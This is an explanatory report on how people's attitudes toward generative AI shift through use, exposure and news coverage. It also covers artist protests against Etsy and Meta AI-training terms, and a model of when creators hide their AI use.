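People encounter AI in at least four ways. They use a tool, such as an image generator. They see what someone else has made with one. They hear about AI's effects from the news or other people. And they live through its spread, as AI turns up in more of what they read, watch and buy. Only using a tool and seeing its output count as contact, because they are first-hand experiences. Living through AI's spread mixes contact with hearsay, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

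Most research on how opinions of AI change is about AI in general, or AI that makes decisions about people, rather than AI-generated content. Someone who becomes less afraid of chatbots after using one might still want AI-generated images kept out of a wildlife-photography group.

### Using a tool

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 working-age adults in the UK did three short work tasks. They improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI, their jobs and politics.

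The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for people like themselves and good on balance. It was also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. People in this group were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology or to someone better at using it. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more fearful and negative.

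People without a university degree may be an exception. In the ChatGPT group, 14% of them thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 6% in the other group. Among graduates, the figures were 8% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference among non-graduates was statistically reliable, but the researchers compared several subgroups on several questions, so one or two such results could occur by chance.

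The ChatGPT group was also more supportive of progressive social policies, especially government-provided training for anyone who wants to improve their skills, and placed itself further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from AI can still foresee trouble for others and want the government to help those people. The researchers did not predict this, but it fits Pew's finding that Americans worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves. The shift to the left is harder to believe, since few people change their politics in half an hour. Participants answered the question about their political position after the ones about social policy, so they may have wanted their answers to match.

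Participants in the experiment gave opinions on AI in general and on its use for office work, but not on AI-generated pictures or stories. All of them had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it. An illustrator who refuses on principle to open an account could not have taken part, and might have responded less favorably.

A smaller experiment from April 2023 found narrower effects. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) compared 220 people who either had a short conversation with a chatbot or did not. Those who had chatted feared the chatbot less, enjoyed it more and had a more realistic idea of what it could do. They were also less afraid of AI in medicine, but their fears about more abstract or speculative uses did not change, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

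The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. With two groups of 110 people each, Schmidt and colleagues would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (*d*) of about 0.38. A rise in agreement from 50% to 58%, typical of the changes in the UK experiment, is a *d* of only about 0.16. Schmidt and colleagues would probably have missed wider changes of that size.

Neither experiment shows what happens after months of use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students learning to program used an AI coding assistant and reported whether their trust in it had changed. Reports of rising trust were more common after the first use, and reports of falling trust after extended use. Some students may have come to trust the assistant less because they learned where it makes mistakes, without turning against it.

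*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students, found that college and university students who used generative AI more tended to feel more positive about it. Yet these students also reported changing their opinions more often, and in a more critical direction, than high school students, whose views were steadier and increasingly positive.

Strong feelings about AI may also wear off over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while their average scores fell for both positive attitudes (from 3.84 to 3.65) and negative attitudes (from 3.45 to 3.17). The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that using AI caused any of these changes.

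Many regular users find AI tools helpful. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of US adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so these figures represent about 61% and 10% of users. Users were less positive about the effect on their creativity, with about 43% reporting help and 22% reporting harm. Using AI may therefore reassure people who do creative work less than people who want help with routine tasks such as email.

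### Seeing what AI has made

Seeing one picture credited to AI seems to have little effect on people's opinion of AI. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales from the experiment Malecki and colleagues ran with 470 Americans, described earlier.

| Average rating | Picture credited to AI | Picture credited to a human | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a realistic threat | 4.59 | 4.50 | 4.55 |
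| AI as a symbolic threat | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| Acceptance of AI as an artist | 2.66 | 2.49 | 2.36 |

None of the differences between the AI column and the others is statistically reliable. Acceptance of AI as an artist rose slightly, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect of that size. The threat ratings hardly changed.

Experiments by another team suggest the opposite. In their basketball experiment, Gabbiadini and colleagues found that crediting the clip to AI raised symbolic threat by 0.67 points. *The emotional impact of generative AI* (Gabbiadini, Ognibene and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by members of the same team, reports three studies with 410 people in total. Participants who saw what generative AI could do reported more negative emotions than a control group, and those with more negative emotions saw AI as more of a threat. A first version, *Does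 ChatGPT Pose a Threat to Human Identity?* (2023), described the same pattern for ChatGPT and for both realistic and symbolic threat.

Chance may explain part of the conflict between the two experiments. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the effect on symbolic threat could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 0.3 in the picture experiment, and a rise of about 0.15 to 1.2 points in the basketball experiment. A true rise of 0.2 or 0.3 would fit both.

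What people were asked before the questions about threat could also have affected their answers. Straight after the clip, Gabbiadini and colleagues asked people what emotions they felt on knowing that AI, or a professional, had made it. Average negative emotion was 2.65 in the AI group and 1.88 in the professional group. People who have just examined their feelings about AI may answer questions about threat more anxiously. In the picture experiment, people first rated the picture, then careers in art, then AI as an artist, and only then AI as a threat.

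The two samples also differed. Nearly everyone in the basketball experiment was Italian, 79% were women, and most had little experience with AI. Malecki and colleagues found that previous experience with generative AI made no difference to the results among their American participants, so inexperience may not explain the stronger reaction in the basketball experiment.

Even in the basketball experiment, feeling worse about AI did not reliably change what people planned to do. Average intentions to use AI tools were about the same whichever source the researchers named. Their statistical model does link crediting AI to lower intentions, through negative emotions and then anxiety about dealing with AI. However, they measured emotions, anxiety and intentions in one sitting, so the order is an assumption.

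How much people like an AI-generated picture may matter more to their attitudes toward AI than whether they see one. Among people who saw a picture credited to AI, those who liked it more were also readier to accept AI as an artist (a correlation of 0.49) and slightly less likely to see AI as a realistic threat (about −0.25). Neither link appeared among people who thought a human had made the picture. Malecki and colleagues take this as a sign that AI art can change minds if people admire it, but it is at least as likely that people already comfortable with AI are more willing to enjoy its pictures.

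Repeated contact with AI could affect attitudes differently from seeing a single picture, though the evidence is mixed here too. Xiong and colleagues found that students with more exposure to AI showed less bias, but familiarity made no consistent difference in the much larger experiments by Raj and colleagues.

### Working for an algorithm and reading about AI

An experiment that began in February 2023 separated personal experience of AI from information about it. Its participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1,502 of them completed all the stages. The experiment concerned algorithms that make decisions, not pictures or text made by AI.

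The workers began with a survey that asked whether algorithms should replace people in public decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should get parole and who should receive food stamps. The researchers then offered each worker one of two further tasks. One paid $1, and the other paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a named member of staff had. They had actually assigned both the task and this explanation at random, and the work was the same in every case.

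Workers read eight expert comments and rated how positive or negative they were. Some workers saw comments that were nearly all about the benefits of AI, such as more consistent decisions, while others saw comments that were nearly all about its risks, such as racial bias. The rest read about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers received another survey that appeared to come from a different employer and asked again about algorithms in public policy.

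Being assigned a task by an algorithm did not reliably change the workers' views on policy, whether they got the good job or the bad one. Yet workers whose task came from an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, and 73% of them could later identify that an algorithm had assigned it.

Workers who had read about AI's benefits became more supportive of algorithms in public policy, by about 0.044 points on the study's combined scale. The largest estimated effect of having an algorithmic boss was 0.010, and its margin of error extends only to about 0.025, so having such a boss is unlikely to have had as large an effect as the reading.

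Reading about AI clearly changed opinions on some decisions but hardly changed opinions on parole. Support for letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among people who had read about AI's benefits than among those who had read about fashion, and 8 points lower among those who had read about its risks. Workers who started out sceptical became more favourable after reading positive comments, and those who started out favourable became less so after reading negative ones.

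Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, and AI was not yet a partisan issue among them. People with firmer opinions might not change them after reading eight comments. For example, an illustrator who has argued about image generators for three years has probably already heard the arguments in those comments.

The experience was also only loosely related to the opinions the researchers measured. A worker may see no connection between missing out on two dollars and how a city should plan its police patrols. The two were much more closely related in the UK experiment, where people used ChatGPT for work and then answered questions about AI. Personal experience may mainly change opinions of the thing experienced, which would also explain why the chatbot conversation reduced fear of the chatbot more clearly than fear of anything else.

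### Living through the spread of AI

Outside experiments, opinions of AI worsened while its use spread. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and by the second, 96% of respondents had heard of it and 45% had tried it.

Both surveys asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing illness, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical treatment and releasing prisoners. On average across the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who thought only a human should make such decisions rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

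None of those decisions involves AI-generated content, and the surveys defined AI with examples such as voice assistants and self-driving cars. So the arrival of a tool for writing poems and emails seems to have coincided with less favorable opinions of quite different uses of AI. University graduates' views stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell in five of the seven cases, while men's fell only for loans.

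American opinion has changed in a similar way over a longer period. Pew has regularly asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the answers up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people. The last column of the table comes from Gottfried and colleagues.

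| Year | More concerned than excited: all adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 | Use ChatGPT: all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

Concern rose by 15 percentage points between 2021 and 2026, but 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when few Americans had used ChatGPT. Over the next three years, overall concern barely changed while the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled, although a change in Pew's wording makes the last increase in use uncertain. The surveys therefore don't show that Americans grew more worried as they used AI more.

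Overall concern has held steady since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, so using AI is not enough by itself to reduce concern. Their fears about work have grown, with the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rising from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, that share rose only from 69% to 72%. Older workers may also expect to retire before the worst happens.

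The Pew and Swiss questions are both about AI in general. The evidence on how attitudes change over time among people who make pictures is contradictory. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* followed Chinese painters from 2021 to 2025. They became more negative about generative AI as they began to try it, and their willingness to learn to use it well fell from 2.29 to 1.73. Their attitudes reached a low in 2022, then recovered and were generally positive by 2025. Over the second half of that period, the surveys of game developers showed attitudes becoming more negative.

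The painters may have found uses for the tools that game artists have not, or felt they had to accept them. Painters who strongly disliked AI may also have dropped out of the study or the profession, leaving those with more favourable views. Whatever the reason, artists do not necessarily become more hostile as they gain experience with AI, and an early survey can measure their hostility at its peak.

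### Why users can be hopeful while the public is not

People who use generative AI are generally more positive about it than people who don't. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) found this among US adults surveyed in August 2024, even after adjusting for age, gender, race, education, income, region and politics. Users' odds of giving a more positive answer about AI's likely impact were about 1.7 times those of non-users (coefficient 0.539). According to the paper, using AI may make people optimistic, or optimists may be more willing to use it.

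If optimists start using AI first, comparing users with non-users can suggest that attitudes have changed when they haven't. Suppose 20 of a forum's 100 members use image generators, and 5 of them (25%) are worried about AI. Of the 80 who don't, 40 (50%) are worried. A year later, 30 more members have started using the generators, 12 of whom are worried. Now 17 of the 50 users (34%) and 28 of the 50 non-users (56%) are worried. The worried share has risen in both groups, but the same 45 members are worried as before.

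Selection of this kind can explain why users and non-users differ, and why today's users sound less enthusiastic than early users did. But it can't explain why concern rose from 38% to 52% of all adults, since many people must have changed their minds for that to happen.

News coverage is a likely cause. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI tripled during the boom, and most of the Americans who became concerned had probably never used ChatGPT. In the experiment with online workers, a few minutes of reading about AI shifted opinions for several days. But good news changed opinions more than bad news did, so coverage would have had to be mostly worrying to produce such a large rise in concern. Neither the Swiss survey nor Pew's measured how AI was portrayed in the news its respondents followed.

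Using AI could be making people more favourable towards it even if surveys of the whole population don't show the change. Suppose that starting to use ChatGPT makes a person 8 percentage points less likely to be concerned about AI, roughly the size of the effects in the UK experiment, and that the effect lasts. The share of American adults using ChatGPT rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026, which would have lowered concern in the whole population by only about 2 points (0.26 × 8). A few months of bad headlines could easily cancel out a change that small.

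People's experience of AI-generated content also changed between 2022 and 2026. Early on, people who saw a generated picture had often looked for one or made it themselves. Now generated pictures appear among real photos without people seeking them out, often with no label. Someone who enjoyed making a Ghibli-style portrait of his cat might still be irritated by seeing fake owl photos again and again. As more people make generated pictures, everyone sees more pictures made by others.

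Reddit posts offer some support for the idea that people's opinions of AI follow from their experience with it. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, written between 2022 and 2025. Expressions of trust in generative AI slightly outnumbered expressions of distrust, and the balance shifted around the release of major new models. People most often gave personal experience as their reason for trust or distrust. But people who post about AI are more likely than most people to have tried it, and they may cite experience because it sounds more convincing than something they read. The posts also mostly judge how well the tools work, which matters less to someone who objects to how developers trained them.

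### Knowing how AI works

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more eager to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups, and between 64% and 74% of each expected this. When they asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all of them chose the customers who knew more about AI.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Most of its studies measured knowledge with quiz questions rather than self-ratings. Students with lower scores were more inclined to use AI for their assignments, and other people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months. Countries with less AI expertise were also more receptive to it.

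Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. When AI does something that seems to need a human quality, such as judging how funny a joke is, people who don't know how it works are more likely to feel awe, which makes them want to use it. People who know about training data and pattern matching are less impressed. In line with this explanation, the result reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

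People can be willing to use AI without thinking well of it. Those who knew less about AI were more eager to use it, even though they were more afraid of it and considered it less capable and less ethical. This may help explain how chatbot use could grow so quickly in a country where half of adults are more concerned than excited about AI. The finding is also compatible with Pew's surveys of AI experts, because Pew asked them how AI would affect the country and their own lives, not whether they felt awe.

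Making pictures, songs and poems seems to require human qualities, so the theory predicts that the people who know least about image generators will be most charmed by an AI-generated picture of an owl. The prediction concerns knowledge of AI rather than knowledge of birds, so a retired illustrator who has never read about image generators could find the picture astonishing and still notice that the wing is wrong.

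The researchers measured people's knowledge of AI but did not teach them about it, so something other than a lack of knowledge may explain why people who know little are keen. They still advise companies to aim AI products at less knowledgeable customers, and warn that explaining the technology could make it less appealing. If they are right that lack of knowledge is the cause, explaining well to a forum's members how image generators work might make them less enchanted by the pictures and less frightened of the technology.

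## How dislike becomes organised opposition, and what it changes

Most people who dislike an AI-generated picture scroll past it, which has no effect on the person who posted it. Dislike becomes a backlash when people oppose AI publicly and together, for example by boycotting a site or closing their shops there.

An artist who complains alone usually has little power. In September 2026, the New York artist Andrew Scott privately messaged someone posting AI imitations of his work, according to the Chinese news report *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (凤凰网, 2026). The imitator admitted using Scott's work as a starting point for AI-generated videos, one of which had 50 million views. Scott explained how this would hurt his livelihood, but the imitator unfollowed him and kept posting imitations.

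The people who protested against Etsy and Meta that autumn had several advantages over Scott. Each company had announced a change that gave many people the same grievance at the same time, and they had a similar stake in it because they sold or displayed their own work on the company's site. They could complain to a company that could withdraw the change, and leave if it refused, whereas Scott's imitator lost nothing by ignoring him.

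These conditions help explain why strong dislike so often has no visible effect, though a few cases cannot show that every backlash needs all of them.

### Sellers leaving Etsy

On 26 October 2026, Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, published new terms of use due to take effect on 16 December. The terms explicitly allowed Etsy and its partners to train AI on what sellers upload. The Straits Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site’s new AI policy* (2026) reports that many longtime shop owners said they had left because of the change.

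These sellers already shared the site with AI art. Etsy lets people sell work generated from their own prompts if they tell buyers about the AI (Lang, 2026, *Artists Leave Etsy In Droves Over New AI Training Terms*). Four days before publishing its new AI training terms, Etsy tightened its rules on misleading AI pictures, and it now requires most listings to include an unaltered photo of the item. An AI-generated owl print mainly takes sales from people who sell similar prints, but the new terms applied to every seller from the same date, so they were much more likely to trigger collective protest.

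Etsy said it uses AI to detect fraud, improve search results and build tools for sellers. James Ossman, its vice president of customer operations, told sellers on 16 November that they still owned their work. Lang pointed out that the terms did not make clear how Etsy's partners might use the same content.

Sataua (2026), in *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out*, describes two of the shops that closed. The Canadian artist Aaron Millard had made 11,200 sales of greeting cards, stickers and gifts in eight years. Cognitive Surplus, which sells science-themed stationery, had made 67,000 sales in 13 years. They averaged about 1,400 and 5,150 sales a year, so both were established sellers with a lot to lose. They also gave up thousands of customer reviews, and closed just before the Christmas season. Okeke (2026), in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules*,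 quotes a post in which Millard said leaving would hurt him financially but that his work was "not free fuel for an AI slop business model".

Giving up that much income is better evidence of strong feeling than a survey answer. But sellers who stayed may have felt just as strongly and been unable to afford to leave. Okeke quotes a Reddit user from a discussion among sellers who were staying. The user described months of research into tribal designs and wanted a right to opt out of AI training.

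It is unclear how many sellers left. Lang wrote that artists were closing their shops "in droves", but Etsy had 5.8 million active sellers in the third quarter of 2026, so even 5,800 departures would have been only 0.1% of the total. The sellers who left may still have mattered out of proportion to their number, because Etsy had been promoting human creativity as one of its main attractions.

On 23 November, Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, announced revised terms, but Millard did not come back. The new terms include a promise not to train AI models designed to replace sellers' creativity or to make "copycat versions" of their products. Okeke compared them with the old terms and found that sellers still grant Etsy a perpetual, royalty-free licence to their content and have no explicit way to opt out of AI training.

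Etsy probably gave up little by making the promise, since it had already said that it didn't train models to copy artists' work. The promise also depends on what a model is "designed" to do. A general image generator is not designed to copy Millard's cards, but if his cards were in its training data, someone could ask it for something similar. Still, a promise in the terms of use is harder to drop quietly than a statement on a sellers' forum.

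### Artists leaving Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to introduce new terms for business accounts on 30 October 2026. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, quotes a clause that would have let Meta use content from websites associated with those accounts to "develop, improve, research, train" its products. For an illustrator with an Instagram business account, that could have included every picture on a separate portfolio site.

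News publishers led the opposition to Meta's new business terms. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 180 Norwegian media companies won a temporary court order against the terms on 28 October, and that Britain's competition regulator announced an investigation two days later. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that a court in Brazil also blocked the terms, and that two US senators, one from each party, asked Meta to withdraw them.

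Meta said the update would help it find accurate information about products for sale on other websites, and was not about scraping news sites. On 16 October, the day after the journalism site Nieman Lab first reported on the terms, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use of the content to "advertising and business products". It later postponed the terms to 20 November, then paused them indefinitely on 5 November.

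Artists also organised a protest. On 22 October, Megan Wimberley, founder of Cowgirl Artists of America, called for a "Meta blackout", asking artists to stop posting from 30 October. She is also deleting all her Meta accounts. Samantha Waldron, who co-founded a photography studio in Wisconsin, deleted its Facebook pages, turned its Instagram business account into a personal one, and removed most of its posts and all its links to other sites. According to 凤凰网, Waldron said the move was long overdue and that she was relieved.

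Artists were still leaving three weeks after Meta paused the terms. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) quotes a CNN report of 26 November in which Nicole McKay, of the Guild of Artists and Artisans, said many US artists had begun removing their accounts. As with Etsy, "many" could mean hundreds or tens of thousands.

The artists had other reasons to leave. Some mentioned Meta's politics in their goodbye posts. Matty Burnham, a watercolour artist in Britain, complained about fake profiles that sold AI versions of his paintings, a problem that began long before the new terms. Meta might not win these artists back even if it dropped the terms.

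Meta also kept considerable access to artists' work after the pause. ABC News notes that Meta can already train AI on ordinary users' public posts. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. An artist who only switched from a business account to a personal one would have avoided the proposed terms, but Meta could still have trained on their public posts. Waldron protected herself more by removing posts, although this could not undo any training that had already happened.

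### ArtStation and AI pictures

Members of ArtStation, where many game and film artists display their portfolios, have objected both to other people's AI pictures and to the use of their own work for training. In December 2022, they filled the site's front page with copies of an anti-AI image. ArtStation responded with a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to forbid training on their work, but continued to allow AI pictures. It said it did not want to be a gatekeeper that held back AI research.

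The protesters could put pressure on ArtStation while staying on the site, because employers go there to find artists, and for a while they kept seeing the same protest image.

*ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reported in September 2026 that ArtStation was now acting against the AI pictures themselves, although some artists thought there was an easier solution. A total ban would be hard to apply to professional portfolios, even if it were easy to announce. For example, an artist who paints a dragon by hand and extends the sky with AI has still shown an employer how well they can paint.

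Nearly four years passed between the protest and the new measures. In that time, image generators improved a great deal and AI pictures became much more common, so the site might have had to act even if nobody had protested in 2022.

### What gives protesters leverage

Etsy and Meta both changed their plans, probably for different reasons. Etsy earns money when its sellers do, and Goyal told them that "our success is tied to yours". Illustrators supply only a small part of what people see on Facebook and Instagram, so Meta could lose most of them with little effect on its income. In public, Meta mostly responded to publishers, who had already won in court. Artists probably benefited from a dispute that publishers were better able to win.

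The artists who objected to Ghibli-style pictures in March 2025 had a visible trigger and a shared grievance, but less to bargain with. Most of them did not supply OpenAI with anything they could now withhold, and the company was gaining users from the trend, so the artists had no good way to penalise it for ignoring them.

Companies also tend to concede what they need least. Etsy gave up the right to build copycat models, which it said it did not want, and kept the broad permission to train AI. Meta kept its existing terms but said it would keep consulting people about the proposed new ones, so it may still introduce a version of them.

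News coverage may make protests look more effective than they are, because reporters are more likely to cover a company that backs down than a hundred artists whose complaints to a website go unanswered.

### How creators respond to a platform's position on AI

People who write goodbye posts want others to know why they are leaving, but some people may just post less without announcing it. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) summarises a study by Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang that measured activity instead of announcements. They followed creators on two visual art platforms, one that launched its own AI image generator and another that banned all AI-generated art.

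Creators became less active on the platform that launched the generator and more active on the one that banned AI art. Their main concerns were that AI would replace them, that AI pictures were poor quality, and that AI infringed copyright.

Activity on the two platforms moved in opposite directions, so a general change in artists' enthusiasm for posting online is unlikely to explain both results. But with only two platforms, something else that happened on either one at the time could have contributed. Artists who disliked the generator may also have moved to a site with a ban. A platform that bans AI could then gain activity even if artists as a group post no more.

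Nobody on the first platform had to use the new generator. Fu, Ghose and Huang suggest that people infer from a company's choices about AI how much it will value their skills. An illustrator who sees a "generate" button beside the "upload" button may reasonably wonder how long the site will need illustrators. People who generate pictures could find the same button welcoming, so the result may not apply to communities that formed around AI art.

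The finding also matters to companies that build image generators, because they rely on people to keep making new pictures. A platform that adds a generator and discourages its artists may end up with fewer new pictures for training future generators.

### Why creators hide their use of AI

On a site where many members dislike AI, people who use it can admit it, hide it or go elsewhere. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model this choice mathematically for a platform that requires creators to label AI content.

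In the model, an AI-generated work has a quality *v*. If the creator labels it honestly, viewers value it at *f* × *v*, where *f* is between 0 and 1. If the creator hides the AI, the platform finds out with probability *β*. If it doesn't find out, viewers value the work at the full *v*. If it does, viewers trust the creator less and value the work at only *f* × *k* × *v*, where *k* is also between 0 and 1. The platform can also add a penalty, *p*, such as showing the creator's work to fewer people.

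Hiding pays when

*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v* > *fv*

The left side is the average result of hiding AI use, and the right side is the certain result of disclosing it. The cost of making the work and the platform's share of the revenue are the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

Suppose *v* is 10, *f* is 0.6, *k* is 0.5 and there is no penalty. A labelled work is worth 6. A hidden one is worth 10 if nobody notices and 3 if the platform catches it. If the chance of being caught is *β*, a hidden work is worth 10 − 7*β* on average, which is more than 6 as long as *β* is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the platform adds a penalty of 3, a creator who is caught gets nothing, and hiding is the better choice only when *β* is below 40%.

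The 10 is just a convenient unit. Wu and colleagues give human-made work a value of 1, so in their units a *v* of 10 would mean AI work ten times as good as a person's. With no penalty, the limit is 57% for any *v*, because *v* cancels out of the comparison.

The limit does change with the audience. The table keeps *k* at 0.5 and the penalty at zero.

| Value left after an honest label (*f*) | Hiding pays if the chance of being caught is below |
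|---|---|
| 94% | 11% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 30% | 82% |

In the 16 writing experiments described earlier, learning that AI was involved lowered ratings by about 6% on average. If value falls by the same proportion, the first row of the table applies, and hiding AI use is worthwhile only if it is quite unlikely to be discovered. But in the test of literary prose, the detector Pangram flagged only 3% of the excerpts by fine-tuned models, so even a small label effect could make hiding worthwhile. Wu and colleagues assume that the platform's detector is right more than half the time, which is too optimistic for text like that.

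Hostility to AI can therefore make people less honest about using it. The less an audience values labelled work, the more a creator gains by leaving the label off. Hostility to concealment has the opposite effect, because it lowers *k* and makes being caught worse for the creator. A community that mainly wants honesty would do best to be relaxed about labelled AI pictures and strict about unlabelled ones. A complete ban, like those on many Reddit art forums, makes a labelled picture worthless, so only the risk of being caught and punished discourages people from secretly posting AI pictures.

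In the model, audiences also vary in how hostile they are to AI. When AI work is moderately good, creators with the most hostile audiences avoid AI, those with fairly hostile audiences use it secretly, and those with tolerant audiences use it openly. Someone who posts a generated owl on the joke forum has little reason to hide how they made it, but would have more reason if they were selling prints to somewhat sceptical buyers.

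Platforms have their own interests, because they earn commission on AI work too. In the model, requiring labels is most profitable for the platform only when AI is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty for hiding its use eventually falls to zero. Requiring labels always lowers creators' total profit, even when it raises the platform's.

These results come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real platforms. For example, each creator makes only one work, so no creator in the model has regular customers to lose.

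### Damaged reputations and false accusations

For a real illustrator, the damage can extend beyond one picture. In McGuire's experiments, evaluators thought less of creators who had worked with AI, even though they rated the work about the same. A client who discovers hidden AI use may also stop commissioning the illustrator. Concealment is therefore riskier for established artists than it is in the model, and less risky for someone who can abandon an account and open another.

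Innocent artists can suffer similar damage. Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is equally accurate with human-made and AI work, so at 57% accuracy it would wrongly flag 43% of human-made pictures. These mistakes harm nobody in the model because creators can appeal for free and always succeed.

Artists accused of using AI can lose an appeal even when they offer evidence that they made the work themselves. In December 2022, the moderators of r/Art, a large art forum on Reddit, banned the artist Ben Moran under the forum's rule against AI art. Moran offered to show them the working files for the painting, but a moderator replied that it looked so much like AI art that it made no difference whether a person had painted it.

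False accusations can outnumber correct ones even when the accusers are fairly skilled. In an experiment described earlier, professional artists judged about 75% of pictures correctly. Suppose they are equally accurate with human and AI pictures, and they judge 1,000 pictures posted to a forum, 100 of them AI-generated. They would catch 75 of the AI pictures and wrongly suspect 225 of the 900 human ones, so three out of four suspicions would be wrong. Most people don't voice every suspicion, and careful moderators look for further evidence, so the share of public accusations that are false is probably lower. But AI pictures can be much rarer than one in ten, which would raise that share.

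Artists can protect themselves by recording how they work, as one professional illustrator now does with most pieces. That takes time and helps only if moderators or clients are willing to look at the recording. Hobbyists who paint for an hour after work may decide that posting isn't worth the trouble. A rule meant to protect human artists can therefore drive some away, especially those whose style resembles the polished look of AI pictures.

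Harsher punishment discourages people from hiding AI use, but it also does more harm to artists who are wrongly accused. A forum could reduce that harm by removing a suspected picture without banning the person who posted it, and by deciding in advance what evidence would settle a case.

### What people say and what they do

People's stated opinions of AI have become more negative. Okeke cites a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Billion Dollar Boy reported that consumers' preference for AI-made creator content also fell, from 60% to 26%, although the 2023 baseline was weak.

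Dislike of AI-generated content sometimes shows in people's behaviour. In the TikTok data analysed by Carney, Riveros and Tully, videos that disclosed AI use got less engagement. Engagement is a better guide to viewers' reactions than a general question about AI, because viewers were responding to real videos. But this result measures the effect of disclosure, so videos whose makers successfully hide their use of AI avoid it.

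AI-generated tracks can make up much of what people upload to a music streaming service and still attract few listeners. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used software to play them repeatedly and collect royalties. If the same were true in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

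Huge numbers of AI tracks have not attracted a comparable audience on Deezer, but the figures don't show how many people would enjoy them if the service recommended them. Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so many listeners may never come across one. New uploads also compete with decades of older music, so human musicians who uploaded their first song yesterday would have a small share of streams too.

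AI-generated text has done much better in the self-published novels described earlier, where books with substantial undisclosed AI text made up about a fifth of sales. Novels and songs differ in too many ways for this contrast to prove that labels made the difference. But readers who would refuse to buy an AI-written novel can't act on that preference if they don't know AI wrote it.

Deezer's new toggle lets listeners act on their dislike of AI music by filtering it out. The number who use it would be a better measure of how many people mind AI music than the number of streams. It would still leave out listeners who dislike AI music but never open the settings.
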